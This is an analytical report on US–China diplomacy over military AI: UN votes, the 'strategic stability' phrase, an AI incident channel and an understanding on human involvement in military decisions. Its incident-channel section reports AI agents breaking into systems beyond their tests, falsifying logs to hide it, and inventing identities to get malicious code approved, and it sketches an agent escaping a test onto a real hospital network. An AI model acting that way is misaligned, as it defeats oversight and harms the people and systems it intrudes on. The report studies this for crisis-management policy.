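| Political Declaration on military AI, final version | November 2023 | Political commitment | Drafted it | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Recommendation | Led it | Co-sponsored |
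| UN resolution on AI capacity-building | July 2024 | Recommendation | Co-sponsored | Led it |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Political commitment | Endorsed | Declined |
| Lima sentence | November 2024 | Political commitment | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| UN resolution on military AI, first version | 2024 | Recommendation | In favour | Neither opposed nor abstained in committee |
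| UN resolution on military AI, second version | 2025 | Recommendation | Against | Did not oppose in committee |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | December 2025 | Recommendation | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | Political commitment | Declined | Declined |
| NPT review conference, final document | May 2026 | None adopted | No text to accept | No text to accept |

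### Why accept a sentence in Lima and refuse it elsewhere?

Each government might have objected to the other texts' wording, forum or sponsor, or to the scrutiny that would follow.

Nuclear powers seem more willing to accept the principle of human control when it is worded narrowly. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul blueprint and the Assembly's resolution also cover the systems around that decision. The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI* (2026) reports that India's delegate took the narrow position in the First Committee in October 2026. But India had not supported the 2025 resolution, if RSIS was counting it among the nuclear-weapon states.

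But China's own publications don't fit this explanation well. China published its white paper on arms control, which contains a broader principle about weapons systems, within days of the Assembly's vote. The American policy is also broad. Washington objected to a text that treated AI in nuclear command almost entirely as a hazard, when Congress had just welcomed it in early-warning networks. Mexico could perhaps have met that objection by adding another paragraph on benefits. Switzerland and Japan wanted much the same change, and one voted for the resolution while the other abstained.

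The forum matters more to Washington. The Trump administration's hostility to the UN explains its change of vote on military AI in general, since the Biden administration had supported a similar text a year earlier. It is a less convincing explanation for the vote on the nuclear resolution, because France and Britain also opposed that resolution and the joint explanation contains no complaint about the UN's role. A Democratic administration might well have voted the same way. Hostility to the UN also doesn't explain the American position at A Coruña, which was just the kind of discussion outside the UN that the American delegation had said it would welcome. China's preferred forum doesn't explain its behavior either, because Beijing says it prefers the UN but gave its clearest commitment to Washington alone.

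The sponsor's identity seems to matter least. China rejected the American declaration, but it also stayed out of texts sponsored by South Korea, Spain and Mexico, and the Lima sentence had begun as an American proposal. France, Britain and the United States distrust the movement to ban nuclear weapons, which has strong support among states like those that sponsored the AI resolution. They criticised four other drafts that year for referring to the ban treaty, but the AI resolution does not mention the treaty, and they did not raise it in their objection.

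The best explanation for Beijing's behaviour is that it wants to avoid scrutiny. China can write a broad principle into its own white paper and decide what the words mean. If it endorsed the Assembly's second paragraph, other governments could ask every autumn when it would publish its policy and how it was carrying that policy out. China is secretive about its arsenal and is unlikely to want to describe the software in its warning system. The paragraph asks only for voluntary information and makes an exception for national security, so endorsing it would have committed China to little. But refusing to provide the information would attract attention once China had voted for the request. The United States has less to lose because it already publishes a nuclear posture review, though it too might not want to explain what it counts as a "critical" action.

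China's relations with other countries may also explain why it abstained instead of voting no. Russia opposed the resolution, and many developing countries supported it. By abstaining, China avoided both a public split with Russia and a vote against governments whose support it wants on AI at the UN.

The two governments also had less to gain than in Lima, where each president received an assurance about weapons that could destroy his country. Malta and Kiribati have no such weapons and could offer neither government anything comparable for its vote.

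If the sponsors bring the resolution back, they could test some of this by changing one part at a time. If China votes for a version without the request for published policies, it was probably objecting to scrutiny. If it still abstains, the sponsors could limit the first paragraph to the decision to use nuclear weapons, as in Lima. A government that refused even that version could no longer blame the wording.

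## "Strategic stability" in the 2026 summit documents

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 and agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Neither government connected the phrase with its own nuclear weapons, although to an arms-control specialist it would suggest a summit about nuclear forces. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit. The Americans wrote about the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea but not about the American and Chinese arsenals. Trump did tell reporters on the flight home that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi and received "a very positive response" (Davenport, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, 2026).

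### What each government attached to the phrase

The American version appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet released two days after the summit. It says the two countries should build the relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", but it doesn't define strategic stability. Most of the document is about trade. China approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year until 2028. It would also address American complaints about shortages of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The White House called two new bodies the "cornerstone" of the agreement: a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods" and a Board of Investment. The fact sheet mentions neither Taiwan nor AI.

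Xi offered a definition on the first day, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He described four kinds of stability:

- positive stability, in which the two countries mainly cooperate
- healthy stability, in which they keep competition within limits
- constant stability, in which they can manage their differences
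- lasting stability, in which both can expect peace

Xi said this would guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", which covers the rest of Trump's term. At the same meeting he called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts".

Wang explained the phrase to reporters the next day, beginning with "This is how China understands it", which leaves room for the Americans to understand it differently. He said in general terms that relations should not resemble a roller coaster and that neither country could prosper without the other, but his conditions were more specific. The *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records his "bottom line", under which both sides must abide by the three joint communiqués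 and respect each other's political systems, core interests and right to development.

The communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982 are the founding documents of modern US–China relations. In the third, Washington said it intended to gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing also treats foreign limits on technology as an obstacle to its right to develop AI. Wang's bottom line could therefore cover both arms sales and chip controls, though he named neither when he defined the phrase.

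The two versions also differ slightly in grammar. In the White House's sentence, "constructive" describes the relationship, so "strategic stability" could keep its arms-control meaning. Xi defined "constructive strategic stability" as a single idea, so the adjective changes the kind of stability meant. American drafters may have missed the difference or thought it unimportant.

The two versions moved closer in September. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), Xi said during his visit to Washington that the governments had added new substance and that the relationship now rested on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The White House had used "fairness" and "reciprocity" in May. Beijing apparently accepted both and put its own term, "respect", first. Wang had used that word three times in his bottom line.

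### Who proposed it?

Many American readers assumed that the phrase came from Beijing. The German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* explains that the Chinese Communist Party governs partly through *tifa*, fixed phrases that its leaders settle internally and officials repeat verbatim. Beijing also tries to get foreigners to use them, so that it can cite this as agreement. The think tank assumes that China pushed the White House to include the phrase but admits that no outsider knows how it got there. The Chinese readout appeared on 14 May and the American fact sheet on 17 May, which fits this account.

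Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University who attended the state banquet, gives a different account. In *Sino-US relations after Xi-Trump summit* (2026), he writes that the American side suggested "strategic stability" during the preparations and that the Chinese side added "constructive". Wu has some reason to prefer this version, because he presents it as evidence that Washington now cares more about stability than competition. It is still plausible, because after Biden and Xi spoke by video in November 2021, Sullivan said they had agreed to look at starting talks on strategic stability, by which he meant nuclear weapons and related technologies. If Wu is right, American officials may have offered Beijing a familiar arms-control term, which Beijing then gave a much wider meaning.

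### Earlier Chinese uses

Beijing had been widening the meaning of "strategic stability" for at least ten years. In June 2016 Xi and Putin signed a joint statement on global strategic stability. They complained that the idea was treated as purely a matter of nuclear weapons, and argued that it should also cover political conduct, including non-interference in other countries' affairs. They also objected to American missile defences in Europe and north-east Asia. The two governments issued further statements in 2019 and May 2025, and in the latter they criticised Trump's plan for a "Golden Dome" missile shield.

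Because China's nuclear force is small, its objection to missile defence fits the arms-control meaning well. But China and Russia also counted interference and the use of alliances as threats to strategic stability, and these are less directly connected with a first strike. Much of the political content of the 2026 phrase was therefore already in documents that China had agreed with Russia and directed largely at the United States.

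The phrase also belongs to a series of names that Beijing has proposed for its relations with Washington. Nye, in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, traces them back to the 1990s:

- 1997: a "constructive strategic partnership"
- early 2000s: a "constructive cooperative relationship", after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and a collision between military aircraft
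- 2011: a "cooperative partnership"
- 2013: a "new type of major-country relations", which Washington never endorsed
- 2026: a "constructive relationship of strategic stability"

Chinese scholars acknowledge that the meaning of strategic stability has changed. In an interview translated in *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump* (Tracking People's Daily), Shen Yi of Fudan University said that in the Cold War the term meant that two bitter opponents had ways to avoid nuclear war even if they didn't trust each other. He argued that the Soviet-American model doesn't fit China and the United States, because their nuclear forces are unequal and their economies depend on each other. He would add political trust, supply chains, technology and respect for core interests to the concept.

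Shen is right that the old model fits unequal forces badly, but his additions are harder to assess. Analysts can estimate whether a new missile would help its owner win by striking first, but they have no comparable way to estimate whether a tariff shows enough respect.

### Three cases

The difference matters most when one government judges whether the other has done something destabilising. The result differs for an arms sale, a chip control and a warning system. The summit documents do not analyse these cases, so some of the positions below are inferences from what officials and scholars have said elsewhere.

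| Case | Washington | Beijing | Arms-control meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms sale to Taiwan | Probably stabilising, as a deterrent (inference) | Destabilising | Little direct effect on nuclear first-strike incentives (inference) |
| Export control on AI chips | Outside the agreement (inference) | Destabilising | No direct effect on first strikes, uncertain effect on arms racing (inference) |
| AI that speeds up missile warning | Stabilising at home, worrying in China (inference) | Acceptable at home, destabilising if it helps American missile defence (inference) | Could go either way (inference) |

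At the time of the Beijing summit, a roughly $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, mainly interceptors for air and missile defence, was waiting for Trump's signature. Trump told Fox News that he was holding it "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip". Shen said that continued arms sales would create "serious strategic instability", and Wu described an end to them as a specific Chinese demand.

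American law provides for arms sales to Taiwan, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said during the summit that policy on the island had not changed. Most American officials would probably call such a sale stabilising, because it would increase China's losses in an invasion. Trump's remark suggests that he sees it mainly as something to trade.

In the arms-control sense, the sale would matter little. Interceptors on Taiwan protect the island but could not stop Chinese missiles headed for the United States, so they barely change what either side would gain from a nuclear first strike. A Chinese official could reply that Taiwan is the likeliest place for a nuclear crisis to start, so a definition of stability that excludes it isn't much use. This argument has some merit, but it also gives Beijing a reason to stop talking about nuclear risk whenever it is angry about Taiwan. Davenport notes that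 China cited arms sales when it broke off nuclear risk reduction talks in July 2024.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* explains that Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power in overseas data centres without buying the restricted hardware. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, told Global Times that Washington needed to deal with the problems it had introduced.

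Shen lists technology blockades among the things that affect strategic stability. A commentary in People's Daily, the party newspaper, similarly argues that competition should resemble athletics, not boxing, and that nobody should gain an advantage by tying up the other competitors.

Washington can answer that advanced chips were never part of the agreement. The Board of Trade deals only with non-sensitive goods, so it seems to exclude semiconductors and AI, as Liu points out in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*. American officials would be more likely to see Chinese limits on rare earths as destabilising, since the fact sheet lists those as a grievance. Each government could therefore object to the other's export controls and defend its own as a matter of national security.

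The arms-control meaning of "strategic stability" does not settle the dispute. Chip controls do not help either country destroy the other's missile silos. They might slow China's development of military AI and so reduce the pressure on the United States to compete, but they might also convince Beijing that it is falling behind and has to build faster.

The arms-control meaning of "strategic stability" has the most to offer on faster missile warning, where the summit documents offer almost nothing. Suppose that an enemy missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 20 minutes to assess the warning, and a launch order takes 8 minutes to reach the crews. That leaves the leader 2 minutes to decide whether to launch before the missile lands. If AI cuts the assessment to 5 minutes, the leader has 17 minutes and can wait for a second sensor to confirm the attack.

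But a government that once found it impractical to launch before impact could now plan to do so, which would make a deliberate attack on it less attractive. In the earlier example of missiles with five warheads each, the side that struck first gained a large advantage. It could not count on that advantage if the other side might launch before the warheads arrived, because they would hit empty silos. But the same software can also make an accidental war more likely, because a government might launch in response to a false alarm.

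Washington would probably call its own AI early-warning system stabilising, since Congress has welcomed this use of AI, but it would worry about a similar Chinese system used to prepare for launch on warning. Beijing would probably defend its system as protection for a smaller force, and object to an American one that helped missile defences find their targets. Xi's four kinds of stability don't help much in choosing between these positions. Either government could claim to be protecting the peace without having to explain how its system affects the other's fear of attack.

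### A useful ambiguity, or a trap?

Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". She argues that Trump wanted visible deals before the midterm elections, while Xi wanted time and recognition. A vague phrase let each present the summit in his own way. She thinks the two boards were the clearest real change, because China can delay purchases, whereas a standing body gives the two sides somewhere to keep bargaining. The arrangement she describes resembles an interest-based agreement, except that the governments agreed on the name of a doctrine and kept their own versions of its content.

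The German Marshall Fund considers the ambiguity dangerous for Washington. It thinks the White House probably took the phrase for diplomatic boilerplate to go with a trade package. Beijing can now call any unwelcome American action a violation of something Trump endorsed, and may back up the accusation with threats or retaliation, which could make relations less stable.

Nye, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of Beijing's labels. He thinks the 2026 phrase is a downgrade because it puts stability first, where earlier ones put partnership or cooperation. He reads it as a demand that each side leave the other alone, with Washington exercising most of the restraint while China keeps building up its economy and armed forces. He notes that Beijing tends to use "constructive" and "stable" for troubled relationships. Xi used both words about Japan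 in October 2025, a week before a quarrel over Taiwan that led to tighter Chinese export controls.

Wang's bottom line supports Nye's point about non-interference. The claim that the phrase marks a downgrade is weaker, because Xi's definition begins with cooperation, and the change is clearer in the label than in his definition of it. Nye also compares the phrase with labels from periods when relations were much better. A modest label that both governments accept may be worth more than an ambitious one that Washington rejects.

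Chinese scholars see the phrase as a serious new basis for relations. In *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability*, Sun and Zhang (2026) call it the first substantive agreement between the two governments on how to define their relationship. Washington had never fully accepted Xi's "new model", and Beijing had rejected the American description of relations as strategic competition. Sun and Zhang extend the term from its nuclear meaning, preventing war, to managing crises. They suggest official working groups on AI, which could build on unofficial talks about military uses, misuse by non-state groups and protecting infrastructure.

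They don't claim the phrase has removed the causes of rivalry, and they expect Taiwan, Congress and American elections to keep causing trouble. Wu is franker about what China gains, saying in his interview that the arrangement "wins time and space for our development". This doesn't make the Chinese commitment insincere, since a government is more likely to keep an arrangement that benefits it. But the benefit could run out, because China would need the time less if it caught up in chips.

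Hong (2026), in *Xi-Trump summit*, suggests judging the phrase by whether the two governments use it to interpret later disputes. She expected the first test to be Taiwan and later ones to include export controls and sanctions. By this measure, the phrase has mattered more in Beijing than in Washington. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth repeated it at a security conference in Singapore on 30 May, which Chinese state media reported with approval. But the Commerce Department evidently did not think it ruled out new chip restrictions in November.

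Beijing's response to those restrictions is also some evidence against the most alarming American reading. The ministries protested, but Xi still met Trump three days later and agreed to develop the relationship further. So far, Beijing has used the phrase mainly to argue with Washington. A large arms sale to Taiwan would be a harder test, because Xi and Wang have both tied the stability of the whole relationship to that issue. For now, the evidence best fits Liu's reading that both governments find the phrase useful and neither has made the other accept its definition.

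### The Shenzhen action plan

Wang said in May that the phrase was "not a slogan" and needed concrete policies. At the White House in September, Xi called for turning it into action (Global Times, *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese announcement gives no deadline, and Washington does not appear to have published its own description of the plan.

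The longer Xinhua account in Chinese says only that the plan should put the presidents' common understandings into practice. It mentions AI elsewhere, in each president's remarks. Xi repeated his call to keep the technology under human control, and Trump listed it with farm products and energy as a field for cooperation. Xinhua kept Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", in his remarks and used "artificial intelligence" in Xi's. The account does not mention nuclear forces.

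The plan has a good chance of including AI, because both presidents raised it and their governments already hold official talks on it. It is less clear what the plan would commit them to. Xinhua's September commentary *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability* (2026) treated AI as part of the new relationship and supported dialogue on its risks. It also argued that the two countries should combine their strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other". An American negotiator could accept dialogue on risks, but would probably see the call to combine strengths as a request to relax export controls.

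Nuclear weapons came up separately in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi also met Putin. In a joint declaration, the three leaders committed their countries to talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* reports that the declaration set no timetable. The leaders also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. This is much closer to strategic stability in the arms-control sense than anything the Chinese announcement attached to the action plan. If the US and China keep the two subjects separate, they could complete an action plan for "strategic stability" without discussing nuclear weapons.

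## The AI incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, 2026

The 2026 summits produced two specific results on AI. In September the American and Chinese governments announced a direct line for warning each other of AI incidents, and both put it in writing. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding about AI in military decisions, but the evidence for it is mostly a television interview.

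### Why the talks resumed

Alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview probably revived the AI talks. The Trump administration was already discussing an emergency channel with Beijing in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so that incident cannot have started the discussion.

The case for Mythos as the cause rests mostly on this timing. In September, after talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent gave other reasons for the channel. He hoped the two sides could agree on the main risks, and he named runaway agents and non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. Mythos fits the worry about non-state groups, since hackers could do great damage with a model like it.

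The summer's incidents made the worry about agents more concrete. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face in July falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, VOA reported. News emerged in August that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

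In the Australian case, an American company's software entered an allied government's computers, though no one in Washington had ordered it. Australia had little reason to suspect an attack, but Chinese officials who found an American software agent in one of their ministries would have much more reason to suspect one.

Neither leadership had accepted the most alarming warnings about AI. Trump called existential fears a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China compete. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. Both governments could still want a quick way to explain a break-in they had not ordered.

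### The September texts

The White House published the American text late on Friday 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the passages on AI from both texts, and they are nearly identical.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
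| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Diplomats from the two countries must have settled most of this wording together. It mentions both risks, which Washington had emphasised in 2024, and benefits, which Beijing had emphasised that year. A Chinese official could cite the word "benefits" to bring up access to technology, and an American official could answer that the text commits the two sides only to an exchange of views.

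The White House also wrote that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not mention this. The difference is probably harmless, because Trump uses the term for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a channel limited to such systems would not have covered any of the summer's incidents.

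Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it is unclear what would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They will therefore need to decide which line to use if, say, an escaped AI agent gets into a military network.

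Chris McGuire, the former White House official who had proposed the American policy on human control of nuclear weapons, thinks these limited results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve. In panel remarks reported by VOA, he said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

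### How an alert would work

Suppose an American company tests an agent by having it attack a copy of a hospital network. The agent escapes from the test onto the internet and breaks into a real hospital's network in China. A few hours later, the hospital's servers start to fail. Five things have to happen for the channel to help.

| Step | In the hospital example | What the governments have published |
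|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company finds that its agent has left the test | Nothing |
| Report | The company tells the American government | Nothing |
| Threshold | Officials decide whether the break-in is serious enough to pass on | Bessent's phrase "serious incident", without a definition |
| Message | Washington alerts Beijing | There will be a direct channel, and Bessent wants prompt notice, but neither government has named the staff |
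| Response | The two governments act on the warning | Nothing |

Detection may be slow if an agent hides its tracks, as those at Hugging Face tried to do. The hospital might notice before the company does. Beijing would then need to ask Washington about it over the line, and Washington would need a quick way to find out which company's agent was responsible. The September texts don't specify whether a government may ask for information or only volunteer it.

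Reporting incidents through the channel depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Trump's executive order of June, by contrast, relies on companies to volunteer access before release. A company might hesitate to volunteer news of a break-in because it could face lawsuits and lose customers. Bessent has said that OpenAI's management, and not "a group of agents", was responsible for the Hugging Face incident, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. That view is reasonable, but it gives companies another reason to want a reporting duty that protects those who come forward early.

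The published proposals differ most on the threshold for using the channel. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

Suppose that in the hypothetical case the agent gets in at 9 a.m., the company finds out at 11 a.m. and the servers fail at 3 p.m. Under Triolo's trigger, Washington could warn Beijing at about 11, which would give the hospital four hours to disconnect its machines. If the governments waited for harm, the warning would come after 3 p.m. and would mainly explain what had happened. But a trigger based on access would produce many more messages. The Australian incident would have met that trigger if the victim had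 been China, but it probably would not have met one based on harm, since OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached patients' records.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, sorts incidents by cause, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. This would help the two governments plan their responses, but it is less useful as a threshold for using the channel because officials may not know the cause when they have to decide whether to call. She also thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance.

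The three suggestions could work together. Technical staff could exchange routine notices of unauthorised access, senior officials could handle cases of serious harm, and the leaders could deal with anything involving nuclear command. This would require much more organisation than a single telephone line.

Choosing a threshold will also reveal the two governments' different ideas of risk. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Washington might want to include large-scale copying of its models, and Beijing a sudden loss of foreign chips or software. Neither is likely to accept the other's addition. They could still agree on a list that began with hospitals, power grids and banks, without agreeing on why AI is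 dangerous in general.

A message sent through the channel has to convince people who have good reason to doubt it. An American official's claim that a break-in was an accident, for example, would be hard to trust because an attacker would say the same thing. The Straits Times reported that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

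A rough calculation shows how much the contents of the message matter. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They assume that Washington would report a real accident 90 per cent of the time and falsely claim one after 60 per cent of deliberate attacks. The message should then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent, which would give them little reassurance.

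An attacker would be much less willing to send a message that included the agent's activity logs and the information needed to shut it out of the network, because that would end the attack. If Chinese officials think only 10 per cent of attackers would send such a message, their estimate of the chance that the incident was an accident rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent.

Such details are useful to a rival, however, because they show how the model got in. Triolo said that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chan suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that gave little away, according to EconoTimes. But such information may also be the least convincing.

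The channel also needs people who can judge the messages. Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Bessent and He, who negotiated the arrangement, oversee economic policy. Their officials could pass on a warning but might struggle to assess an AI agent's logs.

The response is the least developed step. Chinese officials would want to know whether the company had stopped every copy of the agent and what the agent had taken. American officials would want Beijing to hold off on retaliation while they found out. EconoTimes reported in mid-November that public materials did not cover what either side should do after an alert. LaRoche thinks that without a common understanding of how to respond, either government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

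A basic channel would still be worth having. In the hospital example, an early call would at least give Chinese officials a reason to wait for more evidence. They would more readily believe the caller if the two governments had already used the line for smaller accidents and the explanations had turned out to be true.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent described the presidents' understanding on military AI to CNBC on 20 November, the day after they met. He did so in three slightly different ways, all of which The Straits Times quotes:

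- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Suppose a commander sends out 200 drones and lets them choose their own targets for six hours. A human launched the operation, so it would satisfy the last version. It would probably break the version about "any military decisions", because the drones decide what to hit. Whether it would break the version about autonomy depends on whether launching 200 drones counts as a major military action.

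The interview left all the important terms undefined:

- **"Involved"** could mean that a person chooses the target, approves the machine's choice or merely has the power to stop it.
- **"Military decisions"** could include a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, which has to act too fast for a person to approve each shot.
- **"Major"** could refer to the number of weapons, the number of people at risk or the political consequences.
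- **"Autonomous"** could describe a weapon that selects its own targets, or one that only finds its own way to a target somebody else selected.
- **"Launched"** might cover only the start of an operation, or also what the machines do later.
- **"Human"** could mean a president, a general or a junior operator.

Reuters added that the agreement required "other safeguards" but did not name them.

A human can be "involved" in a decision while contributing very little, especially when a machine works quickly. If an AI system proposes 300 targets in an hour and one officer has to approve them all, the officer has 12 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. He said that China's armed forces have sought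 to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. An officer who stops to check the machine's advice loses some of that speed.

Liao also pointed out that few concrete scenarios yet show how an AI error could start a war, or escalate or prolong a conflict. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. Such scenarios would be a practical way to define the terms, because officials who can't agree on what "major" means may still agree that a particular operation needs a general's approval.

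### How firm is the understanding?

VOA reported that the understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks. Washington had not published its own account by the day after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In the Chinese account, as summarised by Global Times, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That account doesn't mention military decisions.

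Trump's remarks are only loosely consistent with Bessent's. According to Frudd, he told reporters at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", whereas in September he had been reluctant to add any. He also told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". His concern about value suggests he was thinking of commercial AI. At the White House he added that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd asked the White House for more detail about the agreement but had received no reply by publication.

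Bessent is a good witness, because he sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting. Xi also plausibly agreed to something similar, since China's 2025 white paper on arms control already required human control over "all relevant weapons systems". But Xi may have endorsed a general principle in conversation, which Bessent then made more specific. Chinese officials could later say they had never accepted his wording.

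The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons was narrower but had much firmer support, because diplomats had spent over a year on it and both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more of what the two militaries do with AI, but it is doubtful whether both sides have made even a political commitment to it. A matching sentence in a Chinese document would largely remove that doubt, as would a joint answer to a question such as whether the 200 drones are allowed.

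### Drones, chips and global rules

Five days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the American armed forces. A four-star officer will lead it. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the new command should start work late in 2027.

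An interim effort called Project Agincourt will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to develop systems quickly. The Pentagon will test the systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, and rapidly expand the ones that work, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

The command doesn't necessarily contradict the Shenzhen understanding. The United States can build any number of drones and still comply with the weakest of Bessent's versions, as long as a person orders every major operation. His version about "any military decisions" would be much harder to reconcile with large numbers of drones, because one operator cannot closely supervise thousands of them. The Pentagon therefore has a growing interest in a loose definition of "involved", and China's armed forces presumably do too.

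Congress has not settled the question for the United States. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither had passed when Frudd wrote about them in November. Definitions would also fit in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump had ordered the department to update that summer.

Washington's chip rule of 16 November limits Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and increases scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department therefore helped write the restrictions while he was leading the AI talks with China.

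He sees no conflict between the two because he treats military safeguards and the AI race as separate matters. But Beijing counts supply cut-offs among the risks of AI, so it could regard the rule as a safety problem caused by the government that had asked for safety talks.

On the day of the new rule, a reporter also asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the chip rule if the two sides could not resolve the dispute.

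Export controls dominated the Geneva talks in 2024. This time Xi met Trump despite the chip rule and spoke in favour of cooperation on AI safety. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Trump is "Xi's best option" for preventing further controls, in an article that The Straits Times republished. If she is right, China has a strong reason, mostly unrelated to AI safety, to keep the AI talks going. This helps explain why the chip rule did not stop the talks, but it also makes them vulnerable, because they would be worth less to Beijing if it concluded that Trump could not or would not restrain the officials who want tighter controls.

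In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" on the same day that Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump accepts rules agreed with Xi, while Beijing would like the UN to take the lead. This disagreement limits where the two governments can work out the details, and for now the SI Dialogue is the most likely place to define what counts as an incident or a major military action.

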